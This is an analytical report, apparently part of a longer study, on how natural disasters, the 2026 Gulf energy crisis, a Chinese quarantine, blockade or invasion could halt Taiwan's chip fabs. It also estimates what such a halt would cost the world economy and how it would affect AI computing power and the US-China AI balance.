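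A bad batch of photoresist did more damage than either earthquake. In early 2019 TSMC found that a supplier's photoresist contained a foreign polymer, scrapped the affected wafers and cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million.

Drought and power cuts have caused smaller losses. In 2021, during Taiwan's worst drought in more than 50 years, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland while TSMC brought in water by lorry, and the company reported no serious loss of output. In April that year, a contractor cut an underground cable in Tainan, which left one TSMC fab without power for several hours. The Taiwanese press estimated the damage at up to NT$1 billion ($35 million).

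TSMC could limit these losses because suppliers could still fly in replacement parts and engineers, and the power stations still had fuel. A much stronger earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan might cause damage that takes months to repair, but outside help could still reach the island.

### The Gulf crisis of 2026

Taiwan's foreign supplies faced a more serious test in 2026. At the end of February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which struck energy plants in the Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route for Qatar's gas exports. Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's LNG in 2025 and 86% of its helium, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French research institute Ifri. The attacks also destroyed about 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, which could take three to five years to repair. The last cargoes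 to leave Qatar before the war reached Taiwan around mid-March, according to Domino Theory's *The Price of Taiwan’s Energy Dependence*.

Taiwan had lost a third of its gas supply and had less than two weeks in reserve, but it had no power shortage. CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, bought gas on the open market. It also arranged for American and Australian cargoes, including some bound for Japan and South Korea, to divert to Taiwan. By May the government estimated it had enough gas through September.

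The state paid most of the added cost. Simorre reports that CPC expected about $6.5 billion in extra costs by June or July, and that power stations paid almost 42% more for gas from April. The government did not pass the increase on to consumers, with local elections due in November. That left the two state energy companies with less money to spend on storage and strengthening the grid.

Losing helium could have hurt TSMC more directly, since no other gas can replace it on a large scale. But TSMC had expanded its recycling after a shortage in 2021, and recovery rates now reach 80% to 90%. At those rates, a plant buys only a fifth to a tenth of the helium it uses, so a given stock lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. Helium prices nearly doubled in some cases, but TSMC told Simorre that it saw "no significant impact at this stage", and the industry association SEMI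 said the fabs had avoided shutdowns. Smaller firms making older chips, some without recycling, faced longer waits and lower margins.

Taiwan got through the crisis because it had money, friendly suppliers and open sea lanes. In a blockade it would still have money and friendly suppliers, but tankers diverted to Taiwan would have nowhere to unload. Beijing used the crisis to argue that unification would solve the problem, promising "full interconnection" with the mainland's energy supply.

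### Quarantine

The mildest way China could interfere with this traffic is a quarantine, in which its coast guard or customs service controls ships or aircraft going to Taiwan and presents this as law enforcement. CSIS worked out two versions in a 2024 study, using tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts.

In the limited version, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that take effect 48 hours later. Cargo ships and tankers must file declarations with Chinese authorities before they enter Taiwan, and China concentrates enforcement on one main port. Coast guard crews board ships that don't comply, and officials threaten the owners with fines or the loss of the Chinese market. If most companies comply, China begins to withdraw its ships after about a week. In the full version, companies need Chinese permission to enter Taiwan at all, and the operation lasts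 more than two weeks.

Both versions are meant to make foreign companies accept China's authority over Taiwan, not to seal the island. A tanker that files the form and sails on serves that aim better than one that turns back, so the fabs might lose no power. They could lose it if shipowners or insurers stayed away, or if Taiwan's government forbade ships to comply. If no tankers arrived for two weeks, Taiwan would use up its gas reserve unless it rationed power. Even intermittent delays could significantly strain the grid, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025).

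A quarantine would also be hard to respond to, since it would look less like an act of war than a blockade would. In the survey for the CSIS study, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily. This helps explain why CSIS thought a quarantine more likely than a full blockade in the short term, as Taiwan News reported. A quarantine would still be far more complex than any operation China has carried out, and CSIS concluded that China would have to go further to force Taiwan to surrender.

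### Blockade

A blockade is a military cut-off of sea and air traffic. Taiwan imports its fuel and about 70% of its food, and in the most likely scenarios China could bomb the stockpiles, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. China might not need to bomb the LNG tanks. According to FDD, sabotage or a cyberattack could disable the terminals, and because few LNG tankers exist, China could cause a long interruption by holding up the handful that serve Taiwan.

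Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 wargames for *Lights Out?*, a 2025 CSIS study, to see how a blockade might develop over 20 weeks. They varied the force China used, from coast guard searches to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). They also varied whether Japan defended Taiwan, how well Taiwan had protected its infrastructure, and whether it had bought extra cargo ships for convoys.

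Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. The study found that electricity production might fall to 20% of normal, a level at which all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops, according to a news report quoted in Isegoria's blog post *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025). That is close to the one-sixth of its electricity that Taiwan would have left after running out of gas and coal. At normal rates of use, the gas would run out in the second week and the coal in the sixth week, so the fabs would lack reliable power for most of a 20-week blockade.

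Taiwan News reported that the blockade was also likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. Each side has reasons to escalate. If Taiwan's convoys get past the Chinese coast guard, China has to give up or use submarines and mines. Once merchant ships start to sink, the United States has to decide whether to escort them or let Taiwan run out of fuel. Cancian and Heginbotham therefore reject the idea that China could blockade Taiwan with few losses and little risk.

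The escalation result is less certain than the energy result. Players in a wargame risk nothing by escalating, and the researchers chose which scenarios to play, so the share of games that ended in war is not the probability of war. The energy result depends much less on the players, because it follows from how much fuel Taiwan can store. But it assumes that China can sustain a blockade for months, an ability FDD considers unproven.

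### Invasion

An invasion could stop the fabs within hours, whoever won. CSIS played out this case 24 times in an earlier wargame, *The First Battle of the Next War*, in 2022. The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) praised the researchers for publishing their methods and assumptions, which military planners usually keep secret. In most runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, with very heavy losses on all sides. But such a victory would help TSMC little in the short run, because missiles could have hit the ports and power stations, and the foreign engineers would have left.

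China is getting better at the mechanics of a landing. In August 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) held a large amphibious exercise opposite Taiwan, which the US Navy's China Maritime Studies Institute analysed in a report announced by Erickson (2026). Civilian landing craft unloaded directly onto the shore, amphibious vehicles drove off ferries at sea, and troops used a floating causeway. But the weather was good and the sea calm, and Erickson does not think China has solved the problem of invading Taiwan.

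### The unannounced fleet of November 2026

China normally announces and names its large exercises around Taiwan, most recently Justice Mission 2025 in December 2025. In early November 2026 it sent out a bigger fleet without announcing an exercise, according to the Reuters report *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026). A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels at one point and simulated attacks on foreign militaries and on cities. The official compared this to a robber who points a gun at a bank teller from inside a coat pocket, so that the teller hands over the money without anyone setting off the alarm.

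Analysts disagree about what the fleet was doing. The Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, two Washington think tanks, thought it was probably rehearsing the isolation of Taiwan with forces from three regional commands, according to the Taiwanese news summary *美智庫示警：解放軍動員三大戰區模擬孤立台灣* (洪, 2026). They suggested that China might want such deployments to look routine, which would give Taiwan less warning of a real blockade or invasion. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, written for CSIS, Yang (2026) thought several operations had probably overlapped without forming one coordinated exercise. If so, the fleet is weaker evidence of a blockade plan, although the crews still gained practice.

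By aircraft counts, the PLA has put less pressure on Taiwan in 2026 than in 2025. It flew 294 sorties around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than a year earlier, according to Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*. The monthly counts for January to November add up to 2,558. In 2025 Taiwan recorded 3,764 flights into its air defence identification zone, according to CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. Not every sortie enters that zone, so the 2025 total for all sorties would be higher.

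The trend is different at sea, where the daily average of 7.67 Chinese navy ships near Taiwan in November was the highest of the year. Connell also records two "law-enforcement patrols" by the Chinese coast guard east of the island that month. They involved only three ships, but a quarantine would require the same kind of operation on a much larger scale.

### What the forecasts say

In their annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing had no plan for an invasion in 2027 and had set itself no deadline for taking control of the island, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Intelligence*. The agencies also said Chinese officials know that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. Many people had expected an attack by 2027 because William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready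 by that year. Bryce Barros, a defence analyst in Taipei, told TaiwanPlus in *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* that this expectation confused China's capabilities with its intentions.

The public version of the US assessment did not explain its reasoning, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), and it came out as President Trump was taking a softer line towards Beijing. According to The Washington Times (2026), it played down China's drills. It also reveals much less about the risk to the fabs than the headlines suggested, because the agencies expected Beijing to keep preparing for unification "short of conflict", which could include a quarantine.

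According to Stephanie Yang of CNN, the assessment names three things Beijing will consider before using force: the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would intervene. Recent evidence on them is mixed.

A purge of senior officers has probably reduced the PLA's readiness. In October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia, formerly one of the two most senior generals. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) points out that the purge removed a lot of operational experience from the top of the army.

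Taiwan's voters moved away from the Kuomintang, the party Beijing finds easier to deal with, in local elections on 28 November. The governing Democratic Progressive Party won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022, and is now more likely to win the 2028 national elections, according to *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026). The Kuomintang kept Taipei and several other posts, so Beijing still has some reason to wait for a friendlier government, but another Kuomintang loss in 2028 would weaken that reason.

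The effect of the Trump–Xi meetings is harder to judge. They met in Shenzhen in November, for the third time in 2026. Trump has said Xi assured him that China would not invade while Trump was in office. Shortly before the summit, Xi urged peaceful "reunification" in a speech that didn't mention force, and in the week of the meetings the PLA flew an average of only four aircraft a day near Taiwan. China has little reason to attack while it benefits from the talks, so the meetings probably lower the risk for the next year or two. But if they lead Xi to conclude that Washington wouldn't fight for Taiwan, they could raise the risk later, particularly of a quarantine.

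The same disagreement exists over China's reputation. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that China's leaders are not gamblers and still care what other countries think of them. It also reports that many analysts wonder whether the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran have reduced the damage that using force would do to China's reputation.

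Surveys of experts sound more alarming than the intelligence assessment. In an Atlantic Council survey published in early 2025, 65% of respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who agreed, which can be higher or lower than the probability they would assign. If every respondent put the chance at 55%, for example, all of them might agree with the statement.

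Forecasting platforms estimate the probability directly, but they have other problems. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose the true chance of an invasion within a year is 2% and "yes" costs 5 cents. A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy "no" for 95 cents and will probably collect $1 a year later, a gain of about 5%. Safe investments can pay nearly as much, so few traders correct the price, and such markets tend to overstate small long-term risks. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters compete for accuracy without betting money, but they have no comparable invasion of Taiwan to learn from.

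### How a small annual risk adds up

If the chance of an attack in any one year is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk in one year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

An annual risk that seems negligible can therefore matter a great deal for a chip plant or treaty meant to last decades. The difference between 1% and 2% a year also matters, but there is no good way to tell which is closer to the truth.

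History helps little in estimating the risk of an invasion. China has not tried to invade Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since the two governments split in 1949. If the risk were a steady 1% a year, the chance of going that long without an attempt would be about 46%, and at 2% a year it would be about 21%, so the record fits both figures reasonably well. The risk was also not steady, because China lacked the ships to invade for decades of that period.

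Forecasters know even less about the decision itself. It depends largely on one man, whose private views foreign governments can only guess at, and on events such as a declaration of independence or a collision at sea. The formula assumes the same odds each year regardless of what happened before, but a crisis would raise the risk sharply for months. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If a warning persuades Taiwan to store more fuel and the United States to send more weapons, China may hold back, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right at the time.

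Most published estimates also concern invasion, which is only one of the ways to stop the fabs. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a quarantine, a 0.5% chance of a blockade and a 0.5% chance of an invasion. Suppose also that these would stop the fabs in 30%, 90% and 100% of cases. All six numbers are invented, but they show how the risks combine:

0.02 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.0155

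The annual risk of a stoppage is then about 1.6%, or roughly 14% over a decade, about three times the risk from invasion alone. A quarantine adds more to this risk than either of the other two scenarios, although it is the mildest and would usually leave the fabs running. Taiwan can also do the most to protect the fabs in a quarantine, because with a month of gas in storage the island could get through two weeks without cutting their power.

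## What would the economy and AI development lose if production stopped?

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, more than either the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. Chatham House and many newspapers have repeated the estimate, usually without explaining how much of the loss comes from missing chips rather than from the war itself.

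### How Bloomberg Economics reaches $10.6 trillion

The economists add up the damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. Based on 2024 plant capacity, a world cut off from Taiwan would lose 62% of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its less advanced ones. In a war, China, which has 32% of the world's capacity for the older types, would also stop exporting chips, and plants elsewhere would run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging.

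Factories then cut their output in line with the chips they can get. In a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics falls by 30%. In a war, those figures rise to 75% and 65% outside China. China's shortfall is only 30%, because the chips it no longer exports stay at home. The damage also spreads to other industries, since a car plant that slows down buys less metal. The estimates of these effects are based on OECD tables that record what each industry buys from the others.

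In the modeled scenario, the United States and China stop trading altogether. American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates in proportion. Fighting also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

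The blockade scenario is milder, and the chip shortage causes most of the damage. The United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other but keep trading, ports outside Taiwan stay open, and the shock to markets is less than half as large.

| Economy | Change in GDP after a year of war | After a year of blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
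| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

South Korea (−23%) and Japan (−14.7%) would lose more in a war than either China or the United States, because their industries depend heavily on the electronics trade and on sea lanes near the fighting. The economists based the 40% loss they assumed for Taiwan on losses in other modern wars.

### What the estimate assumes

The most important assumption is that output falls in proportion to chip supply. Output can fall much further, because many chips are what supply chain experts call a "golden screw", a part without which a whole production line stops. If Taiwan makes only one of the hundred chips in a product, losing Taiwan cuts the chip supply by 1% but output by 100%. Bloomberg Economics also considered an extreme case in which every industry that depends on chips shuts down, which raised its estimate of the world's loss in a war to more than 15%.

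But companies can also lose less than the assumption implies. Suppose a firm makes 50 phones that add $500 of value each and 50 that add $100 each, with one processor in every phone. If it loses half its processors and cuts both models equally, it loses half its value added. If it uses the remaining processors only in the higher-value phones, it loses 17%. Carmakers did something similar in the 2021 chip shortage, when they favoured their most profitable models and General Motors sold some cars without heated seats.

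How well a company can adapt depends on who else makes the part. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales because it has no other source for its processors. PC makers would lose only 30% to 40% of their revenue, because Intel has more than 70% of the market for PC processors and makes many of them itself. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers need, and battery-electric cars mostly use chips made on 28nm or older nodes, which are easier to replace. An earlier version of the model, Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, named substitution, workarounds and inventories as a key uncertainty, and both versions assume that none of them helps.

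Inventories would help for a while. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, while a confidential study for the American chip industry found that many of the biggest technology companies had enough chips for several months. The difference matters most in a short crisis. A company with three months of chips could get through a two-month interruption without losing any output, but would still lose nine months of output in a year-long one. A government could not easily build a general reserve of chips, as many do with oil, because a chip made for one product rarely fits another. Chatham House points out that a company that changes supplier also has to alter its software design and certification.

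Bloomberg Economics thinks a war could plausibly last a few months, but it uses a full year for simplicity and comparison with its other reports. A four-month war would not cut the loss by two thirds, though, because the chip shortage would outlast the fighting and probably last more than a year. Idle fabs could need months to resume exports. If missiles had hit the fabs, the shortage would continue for years, and a first-year estimate leaves out the later losses. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year, because somebody would break it or China would lift it.

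### How much of the loss comes from chips?

Industries that directly use chips produce 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion. This share matches the 5.3% loss in a blockade only by coincidence. If these industries' output fell by 30% to 60%, the direct loss would be 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. The rest of the blockade loss would come from their suppliers and customers in other industries, from tariffs and from financial markets.

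The clearest breakdown of losses in the war scenario is for South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of the decline to semiconductors, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance, so chips account for about two thirds of the total. Electronics make up an unusually large part of South Korea's economy, so chips' average share of the loss worldwide is probably lower.

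These shares exaggerate how much the world would save if it could replace Taiwan's chips. When a chip shortage and a loss of trade hit the same industry, the model counts only the larger loss. If an industry would lose 65% of its output for lack of chips and 40% for lack of export markets, the model records a 65% loss and attributes all of it to chips. A stockpile that completely removed the chip shortage would still leave a 40% loss, so it would save only 25 percentage points. More fabs outside Taiwan would therefore reduce the cost of a blockade much more than the cost of a war between the United States and China.

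### The chip industry's own estimate

In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House urged American chip companies to study what they would lose in Taiwan. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), hired the consulting firm McKinsey to assess the effects of losing access to chips from the island. The report, about 20 pages long, stayed confidential until early 2026, when *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, described it.

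McKinsey expected American output to fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. It called this the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression. The fairest comparison is with Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, because McKinsey's study covered only chips. In that scenario, the United States loses 3.2% and China 8.9%. McKinsey's estimate of the American loss is more than three times as large, and it also exceeds the 6.6% that Bloomberg Economics expects from a war.

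McKinsey's method is not public, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The SIA had a motive to find a large number because it wanted subsidies, but it kept the report private, which suggests that the report was not simply a lobbying document. The two estimates are so far apart that the only safe conclusion is that the United States would have a serious recession and might have something much worse.

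The two studies and a third, by Daniel Carey of Epoch AI, agree that China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States. Carey traced chips through tables of what industries buy from one another and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Bloomberg Economics' blockade figures give almost the same ratio, 2.8, but they only partly confirm his estimate, because both used similar tables and McKinsey's ratio was only about 1.5.

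Bloomberg Economics leaves out two things that would make a war worse for the United States. First, China would probably stop exporting critical minerals and magnets, which many American industries rely on. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). A war could therefore slow fabs in Arizona as well as in Taiwan. Second, AI investment would collapse, and it has supported much of the recent growth in American share prices and capital spending.

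### What happens to AI computing power

If production in Taiwan stopped, the owners of AI chips already in data centres could keep using them for years to train and run models. The world's AI computing power would therefore stay roughly level, when it would otherwise have grown very fast.

Analysts measure this stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce another 23 million in 2026, so the world will probably end the year with around 40 million.

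To see what a stoppage would do, call the stock at the start 1 and suppose that it normally doubles every d months. After T months without a stoppage it would be 2^(T/d), so the chips added in that time would come to 2^(T/d) − 1. If a stoppage removes a share s of this new supply, only a share (1 − s) arrives. The stock with a stoppage, as a fraction of the stock without one, is

[1 + (1 − s)(2^(T/d) − 1)] / 2^(T/d).

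If the world's stock of AI computing power normally doubles every 10 months, it grows to 2.30 times its starting size in a year. A 12-month stoppage that removed 90% of new supply would limit that growth to 1.13 times the starting size. The world would then end the year with about half (0.49) of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had.

Growth is now slightly faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time at nine months in October 2026, which lowers the ratio to 0.46. But the nine-month figure is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and the formula requires the doubling time of the whole stock. The two can differ for a while after sales speed up or slow down. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Partly because of the 2023 surge, the stock still tripled in 2025,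 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it were still tripling every year, the ratio would be 0.40.

The growth of the stock should soon slow to match the growth of sales. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, which is close to a doubling every nine months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable figure for a stoppage that starts now. It gives these results for stoppages of different lengths:

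| Length of stoppage | Stock left if half of new supply is lost | If 90% is lost | If all is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| 6 months | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| 12 months | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| 24 months | 58% | 24% | 16% |

If 90% of supply disappeared for a year, the world would end that year with the computing power it would normally have reached in less than two months, so it would be about ten months behind.

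Whether the stock could catch up would depend on the condition of the fabs and the level at which output resumed. If the fabs were intact and the industry kept building plants elsewhere and preparing new designs during the stoppage, output could resume at the level it would have reached anyway. The stock would then be back to 78% of its normal size a year after the restart. If output resumed at its old level and grew from there, the stock would be only 42% of normal after a year, and the delay would become permanent. Both cases assume intact fabs, and the outcome would be worse if they were destroyed.

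### What the formula leaves out

Chips already in transit would soften the effect at first. A packaged chip that has left Taiwan still has to be installed in a server and then a data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between a chip's sale and its first use. If two months' supply were in transit when production stopped, the ratio after a year would be 0.52 instead of 0.46. But new chips would then take months to reach data centres after the fabs restarted.

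Ageing would matter little in a one-year stoppage because the stock of chips is so young. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. If 5% of the chips in use at the start failed during the year, the ratio would fall by only one percentage point, to 0.45. Owners would also have good reason to keep running old chips that they would otherwise have replaced. Failures would matter a great deal in a stoppage of several years.

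The share of new supply that the world loses, s, depends on how much plants outside Taiwan can provide. The example assumes a loss of 90%. If those plants could provide 20% of normal supply instead of 10%, the ratio after a year would rise from 0.46 to 0.52. To do that, they would need packaging and memory as well as fabs. Mickle notes that the first Nvidia AI chip made at TSMC's Arizona plant, which Nvidia celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In a war that also stopped memory shipments from South Korea, the loss could approach 100% even if the Arizona fabs ran normally.

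Counting chips in H100-equivalents probably understates the loss for one important use, running AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Newer chips are particularly good at this work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the formula gives a ratio of only 0.30 after a year-long stoppage.

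### Would AI progress halve as well?

Losing half the computing power would reduce AI progress by less than half. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Most of that fall comes from better software and from smaller models that do the work of bigger ones, and only a small part comes from new chips. Researchers could keep improving both the software and the smaller models during a stoppage, though more slowly, because they need chips to test their ideas.

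The leading developers could also take chips from other users. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and the top AI labs used less than half of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a year-long stoppage would leave the company with about a third of the computing power it had expected, unless it could rent more of the existing chips. It would probably try to outbid other users, and prices would rise. Small developers, universities and ordinary businesses would then lose more computing power than the worldwide figures suggest, while the largest training runs would lose less.

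AI companies might also run short of money. They depend on investors to pay for their expansion, and a crash of the kind Bloomberg Economics warns about would scare many investors off. But far fewer chips would be available to buy, and the companies would earn more from the chips they had, so it is hard to say whether a lack of money would slow them down further.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a 30% chance that war would prevent AI from doing almost all human work cheaply by 2043, even if researchers had solved the technical problems. Their main example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the sanctions alone would shut down most AI chip production. The stock-and-flow figures make it hard to believe that a stoppage in the next few years would have this effect. Even if the world had to rebuild the fabs from nothing, it would have most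 of the time until 2043 to do so, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents already running. War would have to do much broader damage, or come much later, to prevent AI from reaching that point by 2043.

### Would China's AI come out ahead?

A stoppage would also change who has the chips. If American developers get nearly all their new chips from Taiwan while Chinese developers get many of theirs from Chinese fabs, it would hurt the West's AI more than China's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. It recommends making AI chips in the United States to avoid the risk in Taiwan.

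The argument has become stronger since 2025. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Meanwhile, American AI companies have become more dependent on Taiwan, and Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* raises the same worry, that China might stop depending on Taiwan's fabs much sooner than the United States does.

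A stoppage could reduce or end Nvidia's lead over Huawei in AI chip production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents is 26 times as large. If a stoppage removed 90% of Nvidia's output and none of Huawei's, Nvidia would make only 2.6 times as much as Huawei. If it removed all of Nvidia's output, Huawei would become the world's largest maker of AI chips.

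But new output matters less than the chips already installed, at least for the first few years. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Applied to a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, those shares come to about 29 million in the United States and 4 million in China. Suppose the United States then gets no new chips at all, while Huawei either keeps its output at the 2026 level or doubles it every year:

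| Time since the stoppage began | US lead if Huawei's output stays flat | US lead if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.2 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 5.9 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 2 years | 5.0 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 years | 4.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 years | 3.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

A stoppage of a year or two would leave the United States well ahead of China in either case. China would catch up only after about four years, and only if Huawei doubled its output every year and the United States built no replacement for TSMC.

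Huawei would struggle to double its output every year because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory. About a third of its 2026 chips use foreign memory, which it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile, which also includes dies from TSMC, to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027, 1% of it would be under 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than Huawei makes now. Other Chinese companies design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same fabs and memory.

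A stoppage would also cut China off from foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Legal imports could be larger. If the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TSMC makes both the smuggled chips and the H200s. In a war, the American government could also order data centres abroad to disconnect their Chinese tenants at once.

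China's own fabs would also have trouble, because they need foreign spare parts and chemicals. Bloomberg Economics assumes a war would cause a 30% shortfall in chips inside China. If the same shortfall applied to AI chips, Huawei's output would fall to about 620,000 H100-equivalents a year, and China would catch up even more slowly than the table suggests.

Counting chips also overstates China's ability to train the largest models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers can probably still train models on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

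The economic damage would also affect which country led afterwards. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise with government officials and companies that use chips, and found no good short-term options for dealing with a stoppage. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that the countries best able to withstand the disruption would have the advantage. By the economic estimates, the United States would withstand it better than China. But the Chinese government can direct money and electricity to AI during a recession more easily than the American government can, so a larger fall in China's GDP would not necessarily mean a larger fall in its AI spending.

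The best reason to worry that a halt in production would let China catch up in AI is that its models are already close to American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that most observers believe American developers lead Chinese ones by months, not years. The United States has about seven times as much computing power, so Chinese developers have evidently done a lot with few chips, partly by learning from American models. If American progress slowed for lack of new chips, they might close the remaining gap within a year or two, long before China had as many chips. That would also be evidence against the premise that the number of chips decides who leads. However, China would still run far fewer copies of its models than the United States, which matters if AI agents are to do much of a country's work.

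## Do Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would badly damage China's economy, probably more than America's. Many people in Taiwan take comfort from this and call the chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that the world's need for its chips protects the island from attack.

### Addison's two claims

The phrase "silicon shield" goes back to a newspaper article by Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited a magazine about Asia's electronics industry. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. It argued that an attack would cut off manufacturers that IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies.

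Addison drew two conclusions from this, which later writers have often treated as one. One is that China holds back from attacking because of the economic damage an attack would cause. Addison thought Jiang Zemin, then China's president, would understand that damage even if his officers did not, because he was an engineer and a former electronics minister.

One argument for deterrence is that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of Taiwanese products. Addison compared the island to Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in 1990 and an American-led coalition freed the next year. He believed that the coalition fought mainly for Kuwait's oil, and that American dependence on Taiwan's hardware made similar action "highly probable". The United States had already sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when China fired missiles near Taiwan before the island's first presidential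 election.

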